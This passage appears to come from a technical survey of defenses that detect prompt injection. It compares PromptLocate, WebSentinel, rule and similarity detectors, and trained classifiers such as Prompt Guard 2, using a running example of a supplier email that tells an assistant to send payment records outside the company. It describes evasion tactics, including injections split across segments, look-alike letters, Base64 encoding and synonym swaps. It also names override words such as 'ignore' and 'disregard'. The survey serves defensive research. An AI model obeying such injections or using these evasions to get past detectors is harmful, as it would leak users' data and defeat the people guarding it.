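Jia and colleagues measured PromptLocate's accuracy with ROUGE-L, an F1 score based on the longest sequence of words that the true injection and the located text share in the same order. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across seven attacks, with 4,900 contaminated texts for each. On AgentDojo, which contains more realistic tool results, they ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. PromptLocate could stop an attack without finding every injected word. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where its score was lowest, removing the located text reduced attack success from 92% to 5%.

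The researchers also replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. They ran these tests with the injection at the end of the text, where the standard attack puts it, and again with it at a random position.

| Version | Injection at the end | Random position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Sentences as segments | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Single words as segments | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Retrained detector, one segment at a time | 0.96 | 0.91 |
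| Original detector, growing prefixes | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Original detector, one segment at a time | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| No search for injected data | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Splitting the text by meaning was barely better than splitting it by sentence when the injection came at the end, but clearly better when it could be anywhere. Using growing prefixes helped the original detector a great deal but the retrained one very little, even though the retrained detector still missed 63% of contaminated segments when given each one alone. The search for injected data probably made up for many of these misses, because labeling everything after the first detected instruction gives the right answer when an injection runs to the end of the text.

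Jia and colleagues then designed eight attacks against PromptLocate itself. Some interfered with the boundaries by breaking the injection into small pieces or merging it with harmless text. Others targeted the detector or changed the usual order of instruction and data. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.96, and the attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time after removal. Merging the injection with its surroundings also weakened it, reducing its success rate before removal to 14%, compared with 50% for the standard attack. However, the researchers assumed that a detector had already flagged each document, so PromptLocate would not search a document that the detector missed.

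The method is also less useful when an attacker doesn't need an instruction. If the application judges whether a review is positive, a false complaint about the product can change the answer even though it contains no instruction. Similarly, a wrong invoice total in the supplier's email would change the summary.

PromptLocate is much less effective on long documents. Liu, Jia and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on PromptLocate, used DataSentinel to flag documents and PromptLocate to clean them. Attacks still succeeded 32% to 56% of the time, depending on the task, compared with at least 94% without a defense. DataSentinel caught every attack in three of the four tasks, so most of the remaining successes must have come from injected text that PromptLocate failed to remove. DataSentinel also flagged more than half of the harmless documents in every task, and the application would have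 to search those too.

On a modest graphics processor, PromptLocate needed about 10 seconds to search a 76-word text and 22 seconds for a 356-word text. In *RedVisor*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid repeated scanning by numbering the sentences and having the model write an analysis of any injection before it answers. In a preliminary test, they supplied the correct analysis themselves, and three models then obeyed none of the injections in five attack categories. Locating an injection can therefore be enough to stop it, although this test does not show how often a model would locate it correctly.

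### Removing the sentences that a detector flags

A simpler approach is to score every sentence with a detector and delete the ones it flags. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, trained two detectors on documents from one question-answering dataset and tested them on 900 documents from another.

| Detector | Average accuracy on whole documents | Injections removed, sentence by sentence |
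| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 99.1% | 80% to 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 97.2% | 95% to 99% |

The ranges cover five attacks at three positions. DeBERTa was better at detecting contaminated documents, but it left more of the plainer injections in place when it judged single sentences. The detector that scores best on documents may therefore not be the best one for segments.

Another method trains a model to copy out the injection so that software can delete the matching text. In tests, this method removed at least 95% of injections at the end of a document, but as few as 42% of one type in the middle. Sentence removal was more consistent across positions.

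Deleting sentences by mistake did little damage in these tests. With removal switched on, three models' accuracy on questions about clean documents changed by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point. But a question usually depends on one or two facts, so most sentences can be deleted without affecting the answer. Mistaken deletions matter more when a clerk wants a summary of an entire email, so the application should at least notify the user that it has removed text.

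### Checking a segment against its surroundings

Some segments look suspicious only in context. A form that asks for a card number is normal on a payment page but strange under a news article. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such context to protect agents that browse the web.

WebSentinel first extracts the parts of a page where an attacker might have put something, such as forms, comments, messages and pop-up windows. It finds most of these by their code, but uses a language model to find pop-ups because they vary too much. A second language model then receives each segment together with the page, and checks whether the segment duplicates something already there, pressures or misleads the reader, or requests sensitive data without a good reason. The check also includes questions specific to the type of segment. If any segment fails, WebSentinel flags the page and reports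 which segment failed.

To save time, WebSentinel first removes scripts, menus and other material that is unlikely to matter. When it examines a pop-up, for example, it can ignore the comments on the page. Without this pruning, the model processed 11 times as many tokens and took six times as long, with almost no change in accuracy.

The researchers tested WebSentinel on about 3,700 contaminated pages from five published attacks and about 1,250 clean ones. It classified 99.1% of the pages correctly, compared with 87.1% for the best existing method. They then removed parts of the system and measured errors on one attack and the matching clean pages.

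| Version | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Whole page, no extracted segments | 62.3% | 39.5% |
| Extracted segments, no page | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Simple yes-or-no question to the model | 30.3% | 19.7% |

The model needed both the segment and the page, because it tended to miss the injection when given only the page and could not determine what belonged there when given only the segment. PromptLocate did poorly on the same pages, partly because many of the attacks contained no explicit instruction for its detector to find.

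Wang and colleagues also tested WebSentinel against an automated attacker that repeatedly revised its injections. WebSentinel missed 2.0% of the revised injections, up from 0.7%, but the attacks' success rate fell from 64% to 6%. The attacker seems to have had to make its text less harmful to evade the checks. However, it had only 20 rounds of revision and could change only the content of segments that WebSentinel already extracted.

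WebSentinel extracts only the types of segment that the five attacks in the test used, so it could miss new attacks placed elsewhere. An injection in the main text of an article, for example, would fall outside those segments, and the second model would never check it. The accuracy of 99.1% therefore applies only to attacks in the types of segment it extracts. An email assistant could avoid this limitation by checking every paragraph against the rest of the email, but this would require more calls to the model.

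### How false alarms add up

If the application blocks a request whenever the detector flags any of its segments, every additional segment increases the risk of a false alarm. Suppose that the detector has a false-positive rate of *f* per segment and that its errors are independent. The probability that it flags at least one of *n* harmless segments is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per segment, a request with 20 segments has a 1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2.0% chance of a false alarm. The longest contract that Heimann and colleagues tested had 358 segments, which would raise the chance to 30%. To keep the chance at 0.1% for a request with 20 segments, the detector could flag only about one harmless segment in 20,000. Measuring such a low rate would require many tens of thousands of harmless segments.

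Errors are rarely independent. In the contract study, up to 97% of the variation in a detector's scores depended on the contract, so false alarms probably cluster in certain documents. The chance of a false alarm for the whole request is between *f*, if false alarms always occur on all segments at once, and *n* × *f*, if no request ever has more than one. With 20 segments and a 0.1% false-alarm rate per segment, the range is 0.1% to 2%.

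Heimann and colleagues flagged a contract if any of its segments scored above 0.5. PIGuard flagged 8.6% of the harmless contracts in the study's main collection, roughly the rate expected for a contract of median length if each segment had an independent 0.7% chance of being wrongly flagged. ProtectAI v2 flagged 61%, and the worst detector flagged 92%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 1%, although it had flagged 95% of the harmless email threads in *LongPIBench*. The two studies used different documents and prepared them differently, so a company can't rely on either figure for its own mail.

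Small overlapping windows make false alarms especially likely. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* scores windows of 15 words, starting a new one every five words, and uses the highest score. A 2,000-word document has about 400 windows, and with a fixed threshold, the detector flagged every harmless document of that length. The developer can raise the threshold for longer documents, but the detector will then miss more attacks in them.

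The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the application does next. If it removes the flagged segment and continues, the clerk might lose one sentence instead of the whole email. A company may then accept a higher false-positive rate, provided that anyone who needs the removed text can still read it.

### Instructions spread over several segments

Small segments reduce dilution, but they make it easier for an attacker to hide an instruction by splitting it across segments. The supplier's email might introduce an outside address in one paragraph and refer to it in another. Each paragraph could look harmless on its own, but the model reads both and can combine them.

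Jia and colleagues tested this with product reviews. For each of 30 products, they mixed seven genuine reviews with three consecutive ones that together contained an injection. The injection was meant to make a model's summary call the product poor quality. A handwritten attack succeeded for 30% of the products, and one optimized by a program succeeded for 57%. Each review was a segment, so the researchers did not have to decide where to split the text.

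| Method | Handwritten: injected reviews missed | Handwritten: genuine reviews flagged | Optimized: injected reviews missed | Optimized: genuine reviews flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original detector, one review at a time | 69% | 60% | 82% | 19% |
| Retrained detector, one review at a time | 32% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
| PromptLocate's search over groups | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

The retrained detector had done almost as well on single segments as on growing prefixes when the injection was in one piece. Prefixes made a large difference in this test, where the injection was split across three reviews, because the detector could read the parts together. But the test was small, and the three reviews were next to each other. If genuine reviews had come between them, the detector would have had to connect the parts across unrelated text.

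A developer can use overlapping windows for parts that are close together, and score the whole document as well as its segments for parts that are farther apart. Scoring at several sizes covers more cases but adds chances for a false alarm. If the parts arrive in separate requests, a detector that examines each request alone will still miss the connection, so the developer would have to score new text together with earlier text that the model can still read, including anything in the assistant's memory. The application can also check the resulting action, because the call to the email tool would contain both the payment records and the outside address however many paragraphs the instruction took.

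### An attacker who controls one source among many

An attacker often controls only a small part of a request. For example, an application might summarize product reviews from 100 people, only one of whom is hostile. That person may not know what the others wrote or how the application will order the reviews. One might expect the 99 genuine reviews to drown out the injection.

Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) found in *ObliInjection* that an attacker can succeed without knowing the order of the reviews or what the others say. Earlier optimized attacks did poorly under these conditions. With one contaminated review among 100, two of them succeeded 7.0% and 0.2% of the time against Llama 4. The researchers used a program to search for text that would work on average over many random arrangements, with invented reviews in place of the real ones. A single contaminated segment among 6 to 100 then succeeded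 nearly every time in most of their tests. The attack also worked on models not used in the search, including GPT-4o. Shuffling the reviews is therefore not a reliable defense.

If a request contains 100 reviews and one is hostile, dividing the request by source lets the detector check that review without the other 99. But researchers have adapted an attack to evade detectors that score each review separately, including DataSentinel and one that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Harmless text within the hostile review can dilute the injection just as the other reviews would, so the developer may need to divide each source further.

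Other defenses do not depend on recognizing hostile text. The application could process each review in its own call and pass on only a rating and a topic from a fixed list. A hostile review could then distort its own entry, but its text would never reach the call that writes the summary. This works for reviews because each one contributes similar information. It is harder for the accounts-payable assistant, which may have to compare the wording of an email with a contract and a payment record to answer the clerk's question.

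## Matching text against known attacks

After the application splits a request into segments, the simplest kind of detector compares each segment with signatures of known attacks. It converts the text to a standard form, checks it against text patterns and word lists, and may then search a store of past attacks for the most similar one.

Two versions of the supplier's fourth paragraph show where each method stops working. The plain version tells the assistant to send payment records to an address outside the company, and the reworded version tells it to forward remittance history to a different outside address. Suppose the detector's makers have seen only the plain version.

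### Normalizing the text

A pattern that matches "payment records" will miss the phrase if an attacker has replaced a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet or put an invisible character inside a word, even though a person would see no difference. Normalization reverses these changes before the detector compares the text with its patterns.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written text, gives a typical order of steps for normalizing text. The program first replaces look-alike letters using a table, then converts typographic quotes and dashes to plain ones, removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses runs of spaces. Look-alike letters need their own table because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, treats a Cyrillic "a" and a Latin "a" as unrelated letters, so its built-in normalization doesn't convert one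 to the other.

These steps can make a large difference. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), another paper on detecting AI-written text, invisible characters caused one detector to mislabel 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written. Normalization reduced this to 1.0%, the same as before the attack, and restored 97% of the documents exactly. The result should carry over to injection detectors that compare characters or words, since normalization would give them the original text again.

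Encoded text also needs to be decoded before matching. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that an input scanner for payment agents handled look-alike letters and invisible characters, but missed commands written in Base64 (which represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols) or in the encoding used for web addresses. Because an attacker can encode text more than once, the paper recommends decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning the result each time, but it did not test this.

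Decoding everything would cause other problems, because an invoice reference can look like Base64 and decode to nonsense. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which concerns personal data in web traffic, describes a program that decodes a string only if it has the right form and the result is mostly printable text. The program also keeps the original string. An email assistant should likewise keep both the original and the converted text, since replacing look-alike letters would garble a genuine Russian email.

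Neither version of the fourth paragraph contains anything disguised, so normalization makes no difference to them.

### Text patterns and keyword rules

A text pattern, usually written as a regular expression, describes a set of strings that the detector should flag. A keyword-proximity rule flags certain words when they occur close together, such as "send" within five words of "payment records". This rule would catch the plain version of the fourth paragraph but miss the reworded one. The company could add "forward" and "remittance history", but each addition makes the rule more likely to flag text from an honest auditor.

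*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) sorts its rules into three categories, for attempts to override earlier instructions, give the model a new role, or extract the developer's instructions. Depending on how confident the match is, the application passes the user's message on with a warning for later checks, replaces the matching part with a neutral placeholder, or rejects the message. A smaller scanner applies the first two categories of rules to passages from the document store, and the application drops or flags any passage that matches.

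The plain fourth paragraph fits none of these categories. It doesn't cancel any instructions, assign a role or ask for the developer's text, so the company would have to write its own rule even for an attack this simple. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap when they reviewed 32 attacks that got past their whole framework, which also includes a trained classifier and checks on the output. Twelve used new phrasing, and eight used retrieved documents that implied an instruction without stating it as a command.

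The reported recall of rules varies widely. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026), 75 handwritten patterns caught 14.1% of 248 attacks with almost no false alarms. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026), the patterns used as a baseline caught 68.8% of attacks but also flagged 12.9% of harmless texts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that a single set of rules caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject but only 1 of 60 from deepset, a public collection in which most attacks are paraphrased. The recall of a set of rules therefore depends mainly on whether the test attacks use the wording that the rule writers expected.

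Rules also do badly when the same words can be innocent or hostile. Rai built 120 pairs of texts that share a sentence, which is harmless documentation in one text and an injection in the other. The patterns classified both texts correctly in 17.5% of the pairs. A rule that matched only the shared sentence would classify both texts the same way, so in those pairs the patterns must have depended on other words nearby.

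### Word lists combined with a language encoder

A matching word can be useful evidence even if it shouldn't trigger an alarm by itself. Ji, Li and Mao (2025), in *Detection Method for Prompt Injection by Integrating Pre-trained Model and Heuristic Feature*, use matches as inputs to a trained detector. They made a word list for each of eight kinds of attack, starting with words that were frequent in the training attacks. They then added synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The list for attacks that override instructions starts with words such as "ignore", "disregard" and "forget".

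The program reduces each word of the input to its dictionary form, then records a 1 for each list that contains a match and a 0 for the others. Two more features record whether the text repeats a word many times and whether it has several question-and-answer pairs, which can lead a model to imitate the answers.

Some of the listed words are common in business mail. "Great" is listed under flattery and "manager" under false authority, so a harmless email containing both words would set two features to 1. To account for context, the detector combines the ten features with an embedding of the whole text from DeBERTa, a language encoder. A small neural network trained on labeled examples then turns this combined input into a probability of injection.

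Ji and colleagues tested this on two public collections that they had not used for training, adding the features in stages.

| Version | deepset: recall | deepset: precision | ivanleomk: recall | ivanleomk: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa alone | 77.9% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| With word lists | 79.2% | 95.3% | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| With word lists and the two patterns | 84.3% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 98.2% |

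The features helped on both collections, but the percentages imply only about ten more attacks caught out of 154 in the first and nine out of 412 in the second. The two pattern features accounted for most of these extra detections. The study also covers only direct injection. Neither version of the supplier's fourth paragraph contains any of the selected keywords, so the result for both would depend mostly on DeBERTa.

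### Searching for the nearest stored attack

Similarity search can recognize a rewording that shares no words with the original. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out the steps. The developer collects known attacks, computes an embedding of each and stores it with a label. The detector then embeds each new segment with the same encoder and compares it with the stored attacks. If *x* is the embedding of the segment and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ are those of the attacks, a common choice of score is the highest cosine similarity, the measure that PromptLocate applies to neighboring words:

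score(*x*) = maxᵢ cos(*x*, *a*ᵢ)

The plain fourth paragraph would score close to 1 because the store already contains it. Suppose the reworded version scores 0.86 and an honest auditor's request for payment records scores 0.84. A threshold of 0.85 would separate them, but 0.90 would miss the reworded attack and 0.80 would flag the auditor's request. Such a narrow gap is plausible because ordinary encoders group texts by subject, and all three texts ask for the same records.

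The choice of stored examples matters too. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector that checks text against ten patterns and measures its similarity to eight handwritten sentences. These sentences paraphrase the attacks used in the study's own tests, so good results on those tests would be little evidence that the detector can catch new attacks.

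The detector must also be able to read the input. LiteLLM's *In-memory Prompt Injection Detection* documents a similarity check in a gateway, which is software that passes an application's requests to a model. The check covers user messages, tool outputs and text attachments, so it would examine the supplier's email after the assistant fetched it. It can't scan PDF files, and by default the gateway rejects any request that contains one. A finance department that receives invoices as PDFs would have to extract the text first or let the files through unchecked.

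### A comparison of early detection systems

Gakh and Bahsi tested several of these methods on the same 1,000 harmless prompts and 11,000 attacks that try to extract the developer's instructions. The attacks are divided into 11 classes of 1,000, and each class uses one technique or combines up to four.

Vigil's rules caught 24.8% of the attacks, and Rebuff's caught 33%. Both sets of rules look for commands to ignore earlier instructions, but most of the attack classes either lack such commands or disguise them. Even some undisguised commands got through because they used the word "disobey", which neither set included.

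Similarity search caught 85.9% of attacks in Vigil, with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, and 87.5% in Rebuff, with a false-positive rate of 0.7%. The researchers then added disguised attacks to Rebuff's store of known attacks and repeated the test.

| Attack technique | Recall with the original store | Recall with added examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Letters replaced with similar-looking characters | 71.8% | 99.7% |
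| Long run of repeated characters | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Four techniques combined | 71.8% | 100% |

The additions mainly improved recall on attacks that resembled them. All these figures are probably optimistic, because Gakh and Bahsi chose the thresholds using the same prompts on which they measured recall. At the default thresholds, both searches raised many false alarms.

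They also compared the complete systems and a combination of their own.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with proposed repairs | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Combination of Vigil and Rebuff components | 98.1% | 1.6% |

LLM Guard uses only a trained classifier. Vigil raises an alarm if a rule matches, or if its classifier and its similarity search both flag the prompt, which explains both its low recall and its lack of false alarms. But the test included only 1,000 harmless prompts, so zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%. Rebuff's figures assume repairs that Gakh and Bahsi proposed, so the version they downloaded would have done worse. Because every attack in the test is an attempt to extract the developer's instructions, the ranking might be different for emails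 that ask for payment records.

### Seven techniques from other fields

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, independent researcher Munirathinam looked for signals that neither rules nor trained classifiers use. He adapted seven techniques from other fields and has built four of them.

**Sequence alignment.** Biologists use the Smith–Waterman algorithm to find similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences, even if some parts have changed. Munirathinam applies it to words, comparing the input with 187 stored attack phrases. The algorithm fills in a grid in which *H*(*i*, *j*) is the best score for a match ending at word *i* of the input and word *j* of the stored phrase:

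*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*(*i*, *j*), *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − 1, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − 1}

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is 3 if the two words are identical, 2 if they belong to the same group of synonyms and −1 otherwise. The last two terms allow for extra or missing words, subtracting 1 for each. The score is the highest value in the grid, and the detector flags the input if the scaled score is above 0.6.

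Suppose the stored phrases include "send payment records". The plain fourth paragraph scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, the maximum. If the table has the right synonyms for all three words in "forward remittance history", that phrase scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, or 0.67 of the maximum, which is enough for an alarm. If "remittance" is missing from the table, the score is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, or 0.33, and the detector misses the attack. The actual table has 15 groups of words typical of attacks, such as synonyms for "ignore" and "reveal", so a company would have to add its own financial terms.

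On the deepset collection, adding alignment to the rules increased the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. On NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13 out of 339. For example, a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration resembles a request to see the developer's instructions.

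**Changes in writing style.** Forensic linguists identify authors by habits such as sentence length and the use of common words. If an attacker inserts text into someone else's document, the style may change at that point. The detector divides the document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features in each, including average word length, punctuation, capital letters and the share of commanding verbs. It scales the features so that they add up to 1, then compares neighboring windows *P* and *Q* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

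JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *Q*ᵢ log(*Q*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2

The divergence is 0 if the two windows have the same mix of features and grows as the mixes become more different. The detector flags the document if the largest divergence exceeds a threshold, and it ignores documents shorter than 100 tokens. It might flag the supplier's email if the fourth paragraph is full of capital letters and commands. But if one person wrote the entire email, there may be no change of style to detect.

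**Repeated near misses.** An attacker may send many inputs that each score just below the threshold. The third technique keeps a running average of these near misses for each source, giving recent inputs more weight, and lowers the threshold for a source that has too many. In a test, ten inputs from one source scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.70 and passed. The software then blocked an eleventh input from that source that scored 0.63, but passed an input with the same score from another source. This confirms that the software works as designed, but not that it would catch real attackers, who could use several email accounts.

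The application can offer the model decoy tools that have no legitimate use, so any attempt to call one suggests an injection. Munirathinam ran 20 small tests on software that offers such tools but hasn't measured its performance on attacks. Decoy tools would not help with the supplier's email, which asks the assistant to use its real email tool.

Of the three unbuilt techniques, one would weight detectors by their past accuracy, as in a prediction market. Another would look for sudden changes in how predictable each word is. The third would track untrusted data so that it cannot reach sensitive tools without a check.

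### From a perfect score to zero

Munirathinam first tested the style detector on 80 synthetic documents, 30 of which contained an injection. The rules alone caught 24 of the 30. The rules and the style detector together caught all 30 with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1.000. But he wrote these documents knowing what the detector measures, and the injections used capital letters and blunt commands in otherwise calm prose.

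He then tested it on 50 other business documents that he had not used to design it. The emails, meeting notes, wiki pages, incident reports and specifications were all generated from templates. The 30 injections imitated the tone of the surrounding text. By itself, the style detector caught none of them, for an F1 of 0.000, and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents.

These two scores are not directly comparable, because the first includes the rules and the second does not. In the first test, the style detector was needed for only six attacks. The second test is still strong evidence that the detector misses attacks written to match the tone. It caught none of the 30, and if those attacks were independent, its true recall on attacks of this kind is unlikely to be above about 11%. The test does not measure how well the detector catches attackers who make no effort to match the tone.

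The combined engine, made up of rules, alignment and the style detector, caught 22 of the 30 injections and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. Its recall was 73.3%, its precision 91.7% and its F1 0.815. It caught all 18 attacks that tried to extract data, change the model's role or misuse tools, but only 3 of 6 that overrode instructions and 1 of 6 that asked for the developer's instructions.

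Munirathinam takes this as support for combining different kinds of detector. The test shows that rules and alignment can catch attacks that the style detector misses. But the style detector added no correct detections, and both of the engine's false alarms probably came from it. Without it, the engine might have had the same recall and no false alarms.

The sample is too small for precise estimates. If the documents are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 86% for the engine's recall and 3% to 30% for its false-positive rate. The uncertainty is greater than this because all 30 injections came from eight templates. A result such as 3 out of 6 could mean the engine recognized one template and missed another. A company could reasonably conclude that the perfect score was misleading, but it couldn't use the 0.815 to predict performance on its own mail.

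In two further tests, Munirathinam rewrote attacks using knowledge of how a detector worked. The alignment detector went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to none when he used synonyms missing from its table. The style detector went from 20 of 20 to none when he kept the input below its minimum length. The full engine, which includes a trained classifier, still blocked all 20 of the short attacks, and it blocked 14 with the classifier switched off. But he had designed those attacks to evade only the style detector, so the test does not show how the engine would perform against attacks designed to evade all of it.

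### Speed, explanations and quick additions

Signatures are useful despite these gaps, partly because they are fast. In Ahmed and colleagues' framework, pattern matching took a median of 2.1 milliseconds and the classifier took 18.4. Corll's patterns took less than a millisecond, compared with a median of 49 for Prompt Guard 2. An application can therefore check every segment of every request with little added delay. Speed still depends on the implementation, and Gakh and Bahsi found Rebuff's rules much slower than Vigil's.

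A signature also helps explain each alarm. With a rule, the clerk or a security analyst can see exactly which words matched, so a mistake is easy to recognize and the rule is easy to correct. With a similarity search, they can see the closest stored attack, but not which part of the email made the two similar.

The company can also add a new attack without retraining anything. If a clerk reports the supplier's email in the morning, the company can store its fourth paragraph and catch copies sent to other clerks that afternoon. It should first check the new signature against ordinary mail. Vigil and Rebuff can both add detected attacks to their stores automatically, but if they add a harmless email by mistake, they may flag similar harmless emails too.

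## Trained classifiers and their false alarms

A trained classifier uses what it learned from thousands of labeled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be an attack, so unlike a signature, it can flag wording that nobody has stored. It often has more trouble recognizing harmless text. For example, a supplier who sends a corrected invoice may ask the clerk to disregard the previous one, and the classifier may flag the email if "disregard" appeared mainly in attacks in its training data.

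### Building a classifier

The developer collects attacks and harmless texts, labels them 1 and 0, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. Paraphrases of the same text should go into the same set, because otherwise the test partly measures how well the classifier remembers its training data.

An encoder turns each text into an embedding *h*, and a final layer turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1:

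*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to reduce the average loss over the training texts. For a text with label *y*, the usual loss is

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

An attack that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. In most current detectors, training also adjusts the encoder, which developers call fine-tuning.

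Some earlier classifiers left the encoder unchanged. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) computed embeddings for 467,057 prompts, 24% of them malicious, and trained standard classifiers on them. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It had a precision and recall of about 87% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.764. These figures can't all measure how well it detected attacks, because that precision and recall would imply an area of at least 0.83. The precision and recall are probably averages that include results for the harmless prompts, which are easier to classify.

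The developer sets the threshold after training, using the validation set. With 10,000 harmless validation emails, the developer can aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1% by setting the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten emails exceed it. Another common rule is to choose the threshold with the highest F1. That rule doesn't account for how rare attacks are in real traffic, so it can allow too many false alarms.

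The default threshold of 0.5 may give neither high recall nor a low false-positive rate. On the test data that Jacob and colleagues used for PromptShield, PromptGuard had a recall of 22.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.9% at that threshold. To lower the false-positive rate to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%.

The best choice of encoder can also depend on the goal. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a classifier built on RoBERTa had a higher F1 than one built on DeBERTa, but the DeBERTa classifier caught substantially more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

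### PromptShield

Jacob and colleagues trained PromptShield on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. The harmless half includes chatbot conversations and requests from applications. Most of the attacks come from four templates that add a second task to a harmless request, for example by first inserting a command to ignore the original task or a fake answer to it. The rest come from HackAPrompt, a public competition.

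The test set of about 24,000 examples draws on different datasets from the training set and uses different phrases to introduce the second task. However, both sets use the same four templates, so the test covers new wording and subject matter more than new constructions.

The researchers trained six versions on different base models. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

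| Base model | Parameters | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5-small | 61 million | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 184 million | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 67.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The largest model was clearly the best, but among the smaller ones, larger models weren't consistently better. The training data also mattered. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the DeBERTa version caught 43.2% of attacks, while ProtectAI v2, an earlier detector built on the same encoder, caught 2.0%. More training examples helped the 8-billion-parameter version, but the gains shrank. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 62.0% of attacks with 1,000 examples, 89.6% with 5,000 and 94.8% with 20,000.

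These figures are somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used the validation set. But that set has only about 1,000 examples, so they could hardly have used it to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would allow less than one false alarm.

### Prompt Guard 2

Meta's original PromptGuard was meant to detect any text that might redirect a model from its task, which is difficult without knowing the task. Rai found that it caught 90% of attacks in retrieved documents but flagged 69% of harmless documents, because how-to text is full of instructions. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report the same problem in *LlamaFirewall*. They narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to explicit techniques, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or text that imitates the model's internal formatting.

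Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both based on DeBERTa-family models. Meta has not released the training data, which includes web pages, ordinary prompts, known attacks, synthetic attacks and attacks that testers wrote against earlier versions. To reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, the developers added a term to the loss that penalizes overconfident predictions on harmless prompts.

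On Meta's private English test, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the larger new version caught 97.5% of attacks, the smaller one 88.7%, and the original 21.2%. The original still had a slightly larger area under the ROC curve than the larger new version (0.987 against 0.980), so ranking them by area alone would have put the worse detector first.

The private test covers only the explicit techniques that Prompt Guard 2 targets. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested the larger version on public benchmarks, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. The model caught 69.4% of injections in AgentDojo's tool results but only 10.4% in BIPIA, a benchmark that places injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The supplier's fourth paragraph is a plain command with no explicit override, so Prompt Guard 2 might well miss it. But the narrow scope also kept false alarms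 low. At its default threshold, Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.6% of harmless tool results from AgentDojo.

### Trigger words and over-defense

Over-defense means flagging harmless text because it shares words or structure with attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, explain how training produces it. Let *z* be a text's label and φ(*x*) a surface feature of the text *x*, such as whether it contains "ignore". Training can go wrong when

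*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Intent ought to determine the label, but it is hard to read from a text, while the word is easy to find. If the word appears in many attacks and few harmless texts, the classifier can reduce its loss by relying on the word. The test set won't reveal this shortcut if its harmless texts rarely contain the word either.

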